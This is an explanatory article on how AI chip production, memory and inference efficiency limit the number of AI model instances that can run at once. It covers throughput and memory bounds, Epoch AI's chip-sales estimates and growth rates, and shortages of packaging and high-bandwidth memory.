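# How AI chip production and inference efficiency limit the number of AI model instances running at once

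## What a running model instance is and how hardware limits the number

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text by doing arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights during training. Running the trained model is called inference. An instance is one copy of a model working on one task with its own context, such as a chat with one user or an agent repairing one piece of software. Starting another instance requires chip capacity but no new training, so the number of installed AI chips and the amount of work each can do limit how many instances can run at once.

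That ceiling interests economists and forecasters because it limits how much labour AI could supply. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that companies can double a stock of chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population. Epoch AI is a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's AI chips and who uses them.

### Chips, tokens and memory

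An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are examples. A frontier chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside them. Epoch AI counts the packaging that joins the two as a third input. HBM's capacity, in gigabytes, determines how much data a chip can hold at once, and its bandwidth, in bytes per second, determines how fast the chip can move that data to the arithmetic units.

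Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

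Models handle text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Epoch AI converts a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute into 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, which works out to about 1.3 tokens per word.

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips read the whole input in parallel. During decode, they write the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. This difference affects waiting times. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 3,549 steps by deployed agents. Each step had 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of input and typically about 100 tokens of output. The median wait was 2.6 to 2.7 seconds, and it grew with the length of the output. Longer inputs did not increase the wait within the range studied.

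To write each token the model has to refer back to everything before it. The chips avoid recomputing that context by keeping intermediate values, the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention mechanism, in a KV cache. For one instance at 16-bit precision, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its size as

KV cache = 2 × L × h × w × n × 2 bytes

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel units of attention, each with its own stored values), w the width of a head and n the number of tokens in the context. The first 2 covers keys and values, the last 2 the two bytes that each number takes. The cache therefore grows in proportion to the context.

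The cache grows much faster in some models than in others. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, stores about 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compresses its cache and needs only about 35 KB per token, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). This difference matters for coding agents because their contexts are long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 119,000 tokens of earlier context at each step, which would fill about 60 GB on the Llama model and 4 GB on Kimi.

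### Why one copy of the weights serves many instances

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so all instances can share them. Only the KV cache is separate for each instance, and *FlashAccel* (2026) bases its memory design on this division. In each decode step, a group of chips reads the weights from HBM once and uses them to generate the next token for every instance in the batch, the set of instances it serves in that step.

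When an instance runs alone, the chips spend nearly the whole step fetching weights from memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. Epoch AI gives figures for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At the memory's rated speed, reading the 500 GB of weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per step, however many instances share the step. Reading the cache of one instance with a context of about 8,500 tokens adds roughly 0.0005 milliseconds, so adding the hundredth instance lengthens the step by little more than adding the second.

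The number of instances cannot grow indefinitely, because cache reads add up, the arithmetic units eventually run out of spare capacity, and memory fills. *PipeMax* (2026) calculates that on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, 512 instances with only 1,024 tokens of context each need about 133 GB of cache. That is roughly twice the memory that the model's 32 billion weights occupy at two bytes each.

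### Three different counts

"The number of AIs running" can mean the number of instances held in memory, the number generating output at a given moment, or the number of human workers whose work they could match. These counts can differ by large factors on the same hardware.

An instance is held in memory when its KV cache is on the chips, whether or not the model is writing anything. It is generating when the chips are serving it. For agents, the time spent in these two states can differ widely because an agent often stops to wait for the result of a tool call, such as a command that runs a test, or for a person to respond after it finishes. Zhu and colleagues logged 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. While an agent was working on a request, the model was generating for 41% of the time, and tools took up nearly all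 the rest. Over whole sessions, the share fell to 3.3% because developers left some sessions open for hours or days. With every idle gap capped at one hour, the share was 14.5%.

An open session may occupy no HBM, because serving systems discard the caches of instances that stay idle too long and rebuild them if the user comes back. In the same logs, rebuilding lost caches took 3.8 times as much prefill as processing new input.

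The number of human-equivalent workers measures output, and it depends on how one converts tokens or hours into working days. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session. Counting hours alone, they equate each agent with about four full-time employees.

### The throughput bound

Chips produce a limited number of tokens per second, and each instance uses some of them. Dividing the supply by the use gives the number of instances:

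N = H × s × u × r / (v × d)

- H is the number of installed chips.
- s is the share of them serving the model in question. The rest train models, run experiments, serve other models or do other work.
- u is utilisation, the fraction of r that the serving chips deliver on average, after quiet hours, faults and spare capacity.
- r is the number of tokens per second that one chip produces at the chosen speed of service.
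- v is that speed: the tokens per second each generating instance receives.
- d is the fraction of time an instance generates.

The top line, H × s × u × r, is the whole fleet's output in tokens per second. Dividing it by v gives the number of instances generating at one moment. Dividing that number by d gives the number in progress, including those waiting for a tool or a person.

The product v × d is the average rate at which an instance uses tokens, and it can be calculated directly from logs. The developers' agents wrote 186.9 million tokens over 2,783 hours of work on requests, or about 19 per second. The median speed during generation was much higher, at 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex.

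An estimate can easily count the same loss in both u and r. A benchmarked r already includes losses that an r calculated from a chip's specifications leaves out. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 test runs and found that the hardware achieved about 65% of its rated arithmetic and 30% of its rated bandwidth. Even a more elaborate model can be wrong. Nvidia's GB300 ran Kimi K3 at about half the throughput that an Epoch AI index predicted, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An estimate that starts from rated arithmetic needs a low u to account for these losses, such as the 5% to 30% that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI. With a benchmarked r, u should cover only idle and spare capacity.

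If H is measured in H100e, r must be in tokens per second per H100e. That number changes between chip generations because H100e doesn't account for memory. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Context length also changes r. In Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6, the same chips generate 40 times as many output tokens with 8,000-token inputs as with 128,000-token inputs.

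### The memory bound

Enough tokens per second are no use to an instance whose cache does not fit. The second limit is

N (memory) = free HBM / KV cache of one instance

Free HBM is the memory left on the chips serving the model after subtracting the weights and some working space. Each group of chips that serves the model independently needs its own copy of the weights, so the weights are subtracted once per group. The lower of the two bounds is the maximum number of instances that can run at once.

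How the memory bound compares with N depends on where the operator keeps the caches of waiting instances. If they stay in HBM, the bound applies to every instance in progress and compares directly with N. If the operator moves them to cheaper memory, only generating instances need HBM, and the bound on instances in progress can loosen by a factor of up to 1/d. However, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* explains that loading large caches back can make memory traffic the limit on prefill, which is normally limited by arithmetic. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These tokens need little computation but still take up memory.

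### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a million chips exist (H) and half of them serve one model (s = 0.5) at half their achievable output (u = 0.5). Each chip can produce 1,000 tokens per second (r), each generating instance receives 50 (v), and an instance generates half the time (d = 0.5). The chips serving the model produce 250 million tokens per second. That supports 10 million instances in progress, 5 million of which are generating at any moment.

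If each chip has 200 GB of HBM and its share of the weights takes 50 GB, 150 GB is left for the instances' caches. At 5 GB per instance, each chip has enough memory for 30 instances, and the 500,000 serving chips have enough for 15 million.

| Case | Generating, by throughput | In progress, by throughput (N) | Memory bound | Ceiling on instances in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5 million | 10 million | 15 million | 10 million |
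| v halved to 25, r unchanged | 10 million | 20 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| d halved to 0.25 | 5 million | 20 million | 15 million | 15 million |

Halving v or d would double N, but memory becomes the limit before N gets that high. Lowering v spreads the same tokens over more, slower generating instances, while lowering d adds waiting instances without changing the number generating. With the starting values, memory would also become the limit at the busiest hour, when u approaches 1 and N approaches 20 million.

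The row for a halved v understates the gain in throughput because r depends on v. If each instance gets one token per decode step, 50 tokens per second requires steps of 20 milliseconds. If reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, 10 remain for reading caches. At 25 tokens per second, a step lasts 40 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes 10, which leaves 30 for reading caches. Three times as many instances then fit, r rises from 1,000 to 1,500, and N would triple to 30 million if memory did not limit it to 15 million.

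In general, let a be the time to read the weights, b the time to read one cache and B the batch size. A step takes a + bB, so v = 1/(a + bB), and the total output of the group of chips is

B × v = (1 − a × v) / b

which falls steadily as v rises. This holds while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. Once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, total output stops growing, and a larger batch only slows every instance down.

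Running each instance faster therefore reduces the number that can run at once, so a count of instances means little without their speed. The benchmark behind Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures this tradeoff. It replays real coding-agent sessions on a system and adds agents until the service falls below a set standard. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the speed targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second, so each system gets three counts.

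### Which factors are well measured

H is the most certain of the six. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's shipments from the company's revenue and chip prices, then checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Some error remains because the estimates count chips at delivery, which can be weeks or months before a data centre switches them on, and because the figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

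Much less is known about s. Sales records can identify a chip's owner, but the owner is often a cloud company that rents it to someone else. Google and Meta also use their chips for search and advertising, and Epoch AI calls the relative size of the big cloud companies' main uses "quite unclear". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devotes about 44% of its computing to inference, but this estimate starts from press reports, and a figure for any single model would require a further guess.

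Measurements of d disagree. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that tools took 54% to 73% of the running time, which leaves at most 46% for generation. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts the model's share at 40% to 45% of total time, though tools' share of active time ranged from 0% to 86% on individual tasks. In the workloads of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took most of the time, which puts d above one half. These three studies timed agents while they worked on a task, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured whole sessions and found a d of 3.3%. The throughput bound allows two instances in progress for each one generating if d is one half, and thirty if d is 3.3%.

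## How fast the world's stock of AI chips has grown

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Data centres were probably running about 16 million H100e of these. The stock had roughly tripled in a year. The throughput bound on the number of instances is proportional to H, so it would have roughly tripled too if nothing else had changed.

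Chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell. The totals are estimates, and most of them start from revenue.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the evidence on its sales is the best available. Two generations of its chips matter most: Hopper (the H100 and H200), which it launched in late 2022, and Blackwell (the B200 and B300), which followed in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates the number sold in four steps:

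1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing, without networking equipment. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Hardware is assumed to make up 95% to 99% of it.
2. Split the revenue between chip models, mostly from remarks on earnings calls. Blackwell, for example, went from about a third of data-centre revenue in one quarter to nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next.
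3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts. The range for a Hopper chip in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, and for a GB200, the most common form of the B200, $33,000 to $42,000.
4. Multiply the number of chips by each model's rated speed relative to the H100.

Epoch AI estimated 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% interval from 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so they added 1.37 million H100e.

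Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's count at 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs.

The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang's number influenced the prices in the model. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that had made Nvidia's prices too high. After the fix, the model's estimate of Hopper chips exceeded the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions again. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy. The Hopper revenue figures also differ. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion, enough for about 5 million chips at that price.

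Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more steps. Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom accelerators, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of that. To convert this spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and with a margin of around 60% of the selling price, Google pays about $12,000.

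Google's share of Broadcom's AI chip revenue is getting harder to isolate. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that this revenue reached $16.7 billion in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier. By then Broadcom had also begun shipping chips for OpenAI, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

The count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips is based on a company statement that 1.4 million had "landed" by February 2026, and the count of Huawei chips is based on other analysts' estimates.

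### How large the errors are

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* for one chip model in one quarter span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction. The total should be more accurate because some errors cancel, though a wrong price affects every quarter estimated from it.

Past revisions also give an idea of the error. Before Amazon's statement, Epoch AI had estimated Trainium2 sales from the size of two large data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. It put the total at 2.5 million chips and was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. The correction to 1.4 million lowered the estimated world total by about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 5%. In January 2026, Epoch AI also raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing capacity by 36%, although the number of chips rose by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google switched to newer models sooner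 than it had assumed.

The totals leave out several makers, including Cerebras and Intel, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the missing makers account for less than 10% of the world's capacity. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. The totals also leave out consumer graphics cards, though some people run AI models on them.

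### The growth record

In January 2026, The Decoder reported a total of 15 million H100e. That figure included Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025, which is much of the reason it is lower than the 20 million H100e sold by the end of December.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates since then. They differ in what they measure and in the years they cover.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
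|---|---|---|
| Total capacity of Nvidia's chips | since 2019 | 2.3 times |
| Capacity sold per quarter, all makers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) |
| Capacity sold per quarter, all makers | 2023 | about 6 times |
| Capacity sold per quarter, all makers | since 2024 | about 2.5 times |
| Capacity added during the year | 2025 against 2024 | 2.7 times |
| Total stock | during 2025 | about 3 times |
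| Total stock | one year, in a November 2026 estimate | 2.6 times |

Epoch AI presents the rate of 3.3 times a year as growth in total available capacity, but fits the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter. The lower rate of 2.5, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, also describes quarterly sales. The first rate is higher because it includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The January 2026 estimates add up to sales of about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, 5.9 times as many. Sales double every 7 months at the higher rate and every 9 months at the lower one.

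Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a gap between generations of chips, since a trend that ends just before a new generation arrives tends to look too slow. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had not recognised any revenue from it by the end of July 2026. Earlier data give some support to this explanation, because performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

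Epoch AI updated the sales data in *AI chips* again on 24 November 2026. The published growth rates imply a stock of roughly 40 million H100e at the end of September 2026. Applying growth of 2.6 times a year to the 16 million sold by September 2025 gives 42 million. If quarterly sales instead grow 2.5 times a year from about 4 million at the end of 2025, when the stock was 20 million, the result is 39 million. Both estimates are extrapolations and would miss a sudden change in sales during 2026.

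### Why the stock and sales grow at different rates

The stock is the sum of all past sales, so its growth over a year depends on how large the new sales are compared with what was there before:

growth of the stock = 1 + (capacity added in the year / stock at the start of the year)

Suppose the stock starts at 1 million H100e and companies add 3 million in the first year. Sales then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year until the fifth year, when they stop growing. These numbers are invented.

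| Year | Added (millions) | Stock at end of year (millions) | Growth of sales | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | | 4.0 times |
| 2 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 46.9 | 77.1 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 46.9 | 124.0 | none | 1.6 times |

The stock grows faster than sales at first because the initial 1 million is small compared with the yearly additions. As the stock builds up, its growth falls towards 2.5 times a year. The real figures follow a similar path after the surge of 2023. The stock tripled in 2025 while yearly additions grew 2.7 times, and the later estimate of the stock's growth is 2.6 times a year.

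Even if chip sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise by 60% in the following year. A slowdown in sales therefore takes time to affect the number of instances the stock can support.

### Installation and retirement

H should include only running chips, so the delay between sale and installation matters. If sales grow at a steady rate, a fixed delay lowers the running stock but doesn't change its growth rate. With a one-quarter delay, the running stock at the end of 2025 equals the total sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a two-quarter delay, it is about 12 million.

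The evidence on the length of the delay is mixed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it said weeks. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for instance when Nvidia sells them to a server manufacturer. The delay could then be longer than the installation time.

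Retiring old chips matters much less at current growth rates. Epoch AI doesn't subtract old chips from the stock, and it puts their typical life at three to six years. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, chips more than five years old make up 1/2.5⁵, or about 1%, of all the capacity ever sold, and chips more than three years old make up about 6%. At growth of 1.5 times a year, the five-year share would be 13%, so the stock estimate would need a significant correction for retired chips if growth slowed.

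### More chips and better chips

Sales measured in H100e can grow because companies buy more chips or because each chip is more powerful. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, better chips accounted for almost all of the growth. The number of chips sold rose 13%, from 1.88 million to 2.13 million. Their combined capacity rose from 1.23 million H100e to 3.50 million, mainly because the average chip went from 0.65 to 1.65 H100e. These figures are sums of Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, excluding those for Amazon, which Epoch later cut.

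Most of that improvement came from Blackwell replacing Hopper. A Blackwell GPU joins two large dies, while a Hopper GPU has only one, so part of the improvement came from using more silicon per chip. As a result, the industry's need for silicon grew faster than the number of chips.

Whether growth in Google's TPU capacity comes mainly from more chips or more powerful ones depends on the period measured. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Most of that growth came from the larger number of chips, since the average chip's capacity rose by about 21%. Over a full year, nearly all the growth came from more powerful chips. In the third quarter of 2025, Google bought about 780,000 TPUs with a capacity of 0.8 million H100e.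 A year later, the number of chips was almost the same and the capacity was 2.5 times as high. The number must have dropped in between, to about 485,000 in the second quarter of 2026, so the 65% jump was largely a recovery. The full-year comparison uses two editions of the data, and a revision like the one in January 2026 could shift it.

Industry-wide sales growth is also consistent with company spending. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives growth of about 2.5 times a year, the same as the growth in quarterly sales since 2024. The match is rough because capital spending includes buildings and other equipment, and the periods don't match exactly.

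### Makers and countries

The shares below are for capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025. They use the January 2026 estimates, except that Amazon's figure reflects the later cut to its Trainium2 sales.

| Maker | Capacity sold (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 | 64% |
| Google | 0.80 | 21% |
| Amazon | 0.22 | 6% |
| AMD | 0.20 | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.13 | 4% |

Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself.

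Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equal to 530,000 H100e or around 4% to 5% of world sales that year. Its stated interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e looks narrow given how much other estimates differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted about 805,000 chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000, perhaps because it left out chips with imported parts. Epoch AI stays close to SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, but each counts as only 0.26 H100e, so they add less than 30,000 H100e in total.

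American export rules also make China's share look smaller in H100e than in chips. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a slowed-down Hopper chip for the Chinese market, in 2024 and 2025, but they add up to only 224,000 H100e.

Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips to China's stock. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A Hopper chip cost roughly $28,000 in 2024, so $3 billion would buy about 100,000 of them. That is small compared with China's stock, which is a tenth of the world total, but chips may also be smuggled through other routes.

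### Memory bandwidth as a second measure

Because H100e leaves out memory, Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends on arithmetic. For inference, two chips with the same H100e can differ greatly. An H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. A B300 counts the same as a B200, although it has about 100 GB more memory. For a model with long contexts, the extra memory could hold the caches of many more instances.

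Total memory bandwidth is a rough alternative measure. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together move about 70 million terabytes per second, and this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying the number of chips of each model by the bandwidth on that model's data sheet. Nvidia doesn't report sales of its H100 and H200 Hopper chips separately, so Epoch AI modelled the shift from one to the other as an S-shaped curve. It fitted the curve to six pieces of evidence, including reports that H200s were in the majority by the end of 2024.

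The uncertainty is wider than the published range of 68 to 75 million, because Epoch AI varied only which version of each chip customers had bought, and the sales estimates have errors of their own. Comparing bandwidth's growth of 4.1 times with the 3.3 times for computing capacity is also risky. The bandwidth figure is a running total that starts in 2022, while the 3.3 comes from quarterly sales, and a new running total grows quickly at first, as in the invented example.

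Still, the stock's ability to serve models has probably grown faster than its H100e total. The memory added to the H200 and B300 supports this, as does Li's estimate for running agents. Growth in bandwidth depends on a steady supply of HBM, and AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's HBM production in 2025.

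## What limits chip production: wafers, packaging and memory

An AI accelerator needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the packaging that joins them. A shortage of any one limits how many accelerators factories can finish. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024, and memory became the scarcest during 2025. By late 2026 all three were in short supply.

### From wafer to finished chip

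TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity, makes the logic dies on 12-inch silicon wafers. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, while Google's TPUv7 uses the newer 3 nm process, which fits more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $17,500 for 5 nm and $20,000 for 3 nm. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Typically 50% to 85% of the dies pass testing, and larger dies fail more often.

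Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They stack thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and wire them together vertically. HBM therefore competes with the memory in phones, laptops and servers for production lines.

TSMC then joins the parts in a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data between them. TSMC processes interposers as whole wafers, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. When a package fails, the dies and memory already attached to it are lost. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages succeed in the older version of the process, and somewhat fewer in the version for Blackwell.

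The whole sequence takes months. In Epoch AI's model, TSMC finishes the logic die about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

### Why the scarcest input sets output

Let W, C and M be the monthly supplies of logic wafers, packaging wafers and memory, and let w, c and m be the amounts that one finished chip uses, including losses. Then

chips per month = the smallest of W / w, C / c and M / m

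Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month there are enough logic wafers for 3 million chips, enough packaging capacity for 700,000, and 150 million GB of HBM. If each chip carries 288 GB, the memory limits output to about 520,000 chips a month, and doubling the packaging capacity would add nothing. If designers cut the memory on each chip to 192 GB, there would be enough for about 780,000 chips, and packaging would become the limit at 700,000.

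That cut would raise the number of chips by about a third, but their total memory could never exceed 150 million GB. More chips of this kind would raise the throughput bound on the number of instances much more than the memory bound.

### The shortage moves from packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of wafers, packaging and memory (HBM) went to the four largest designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It started with chip sales and added chips that were still unsold or unfinished. It then multiplied the number of each type of chip by the wafers, packaging and memory that one chip needs, and divided the totals by world supply. It estimated wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer, and HBM supply from memory makers' statements about the size of the market.

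In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12% of advanced logic output. A quarterly version of the model, with different assumptions about timing and unfinished chips, gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. These differences are far smaller than the gap between logic and the other two.

The quarterly estimates show the change in the bottleneck:

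| Quarter | Share of CoWoS supply used | Share of HBM supply used |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging constraints eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025. Memory supply tightened partly because each chip needed more memory. A B300 has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in an H100. American export controls also increased the four designers' share of HBM. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks in that month alone. Once those sales stopped, the American designers could buy that supply.

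The quarterly shares are less reliable than the annual ones. The HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia held in inventory, which the company doesn't disclose. Supply that the four designers didn't use wasn't necessarily spare, because some of it may have gone to several smaller designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

The supply of logic wafers limited AI chip production less than packaging or HBM did, because most of the wafers went into other products. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers together. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but more packaging or HBM required new capacity.

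### What the ingredients cost

Memory is also the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that its share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed near 13%. The rise in memory's share is likely but not certain, because if every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, the share could instead have fallen from 62% to 54%. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

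These costs are small compared with what customers pay. The components of an H200 cost about $3,480, while a Hopper chip sold for at least $25,000 in 2024. So Nvidia can pay much more for scarce inputs and still make a profit, which gives it an advantage over a phone maker bidding for the same wafers or memory. But a higher bid only moves existing supply from one buyer to another, and increasing the total supply requires new factories.

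### Packaging in late 2026

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and the trade press. The first three rows are Epoch AI's year-end values. The later rows are estimates and reported plans, some of which may not be year-end values.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
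| 2026 | 106,000 to 130,000 |
| 2027 | 200,000 to 227,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

The figures of 106,000 and 227,000 are industry estimates cited by the research firm TrendForce, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The Taiwanese newspaper China Times gave more than 130,000 and 200,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026). The two sets of estimates differ for 2026, but both imply growth of 1.7 to 1.8 times a year from the end of 2025 to 2027. The figure for 2028 is the weakest because it comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report.

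Despite this growth, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that packaging was ["so tight that now it limits my customers' growth"](TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

 Wei said he would welcome competing packaging methods, because they would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Some of that packaging work is already moving to other companies. The research firm DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor, two packaging companies, to need 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like capacity in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, mostly for server processors that TSMC has no room for. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the forecast in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Amazon also plans to package some of its Trainium3 chips with Intel's technology from the first half of 2027.

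The number of chips grows more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on a wafer. Blackwell has eight HBM stacks. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC plans a package for 2028 that holds up to 20. Testing also takes longer. Tom's Hardware reported that a Blackwell chip needs three to four times as long for testing as a Hopper chip, and that Rubin could need up to seven times as long.

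### Memory in late 2026

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027 and supply to stay tight throughout the year. Samsung has reportedly asked for more than $4 per gigabit for its new HBM4, compared with about $1.50 for its current HBM3E, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). At $4.50 per gigabit, 288 GB of memory would cost about $10,400, compared with $3,500 at $1.50. The HBM4 prices are asking prices, and the final contract prices may be lower.

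Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that HBM is no longer always the best use of a memory maker's wafers. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of ordinary server DRAM began to earn more than a wafer of HBM. In June, South Korean media reported that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of its lines to HBM4 and shifting capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). AI companies may therefore have to pay more for HBM just to keep the wafers they already get.

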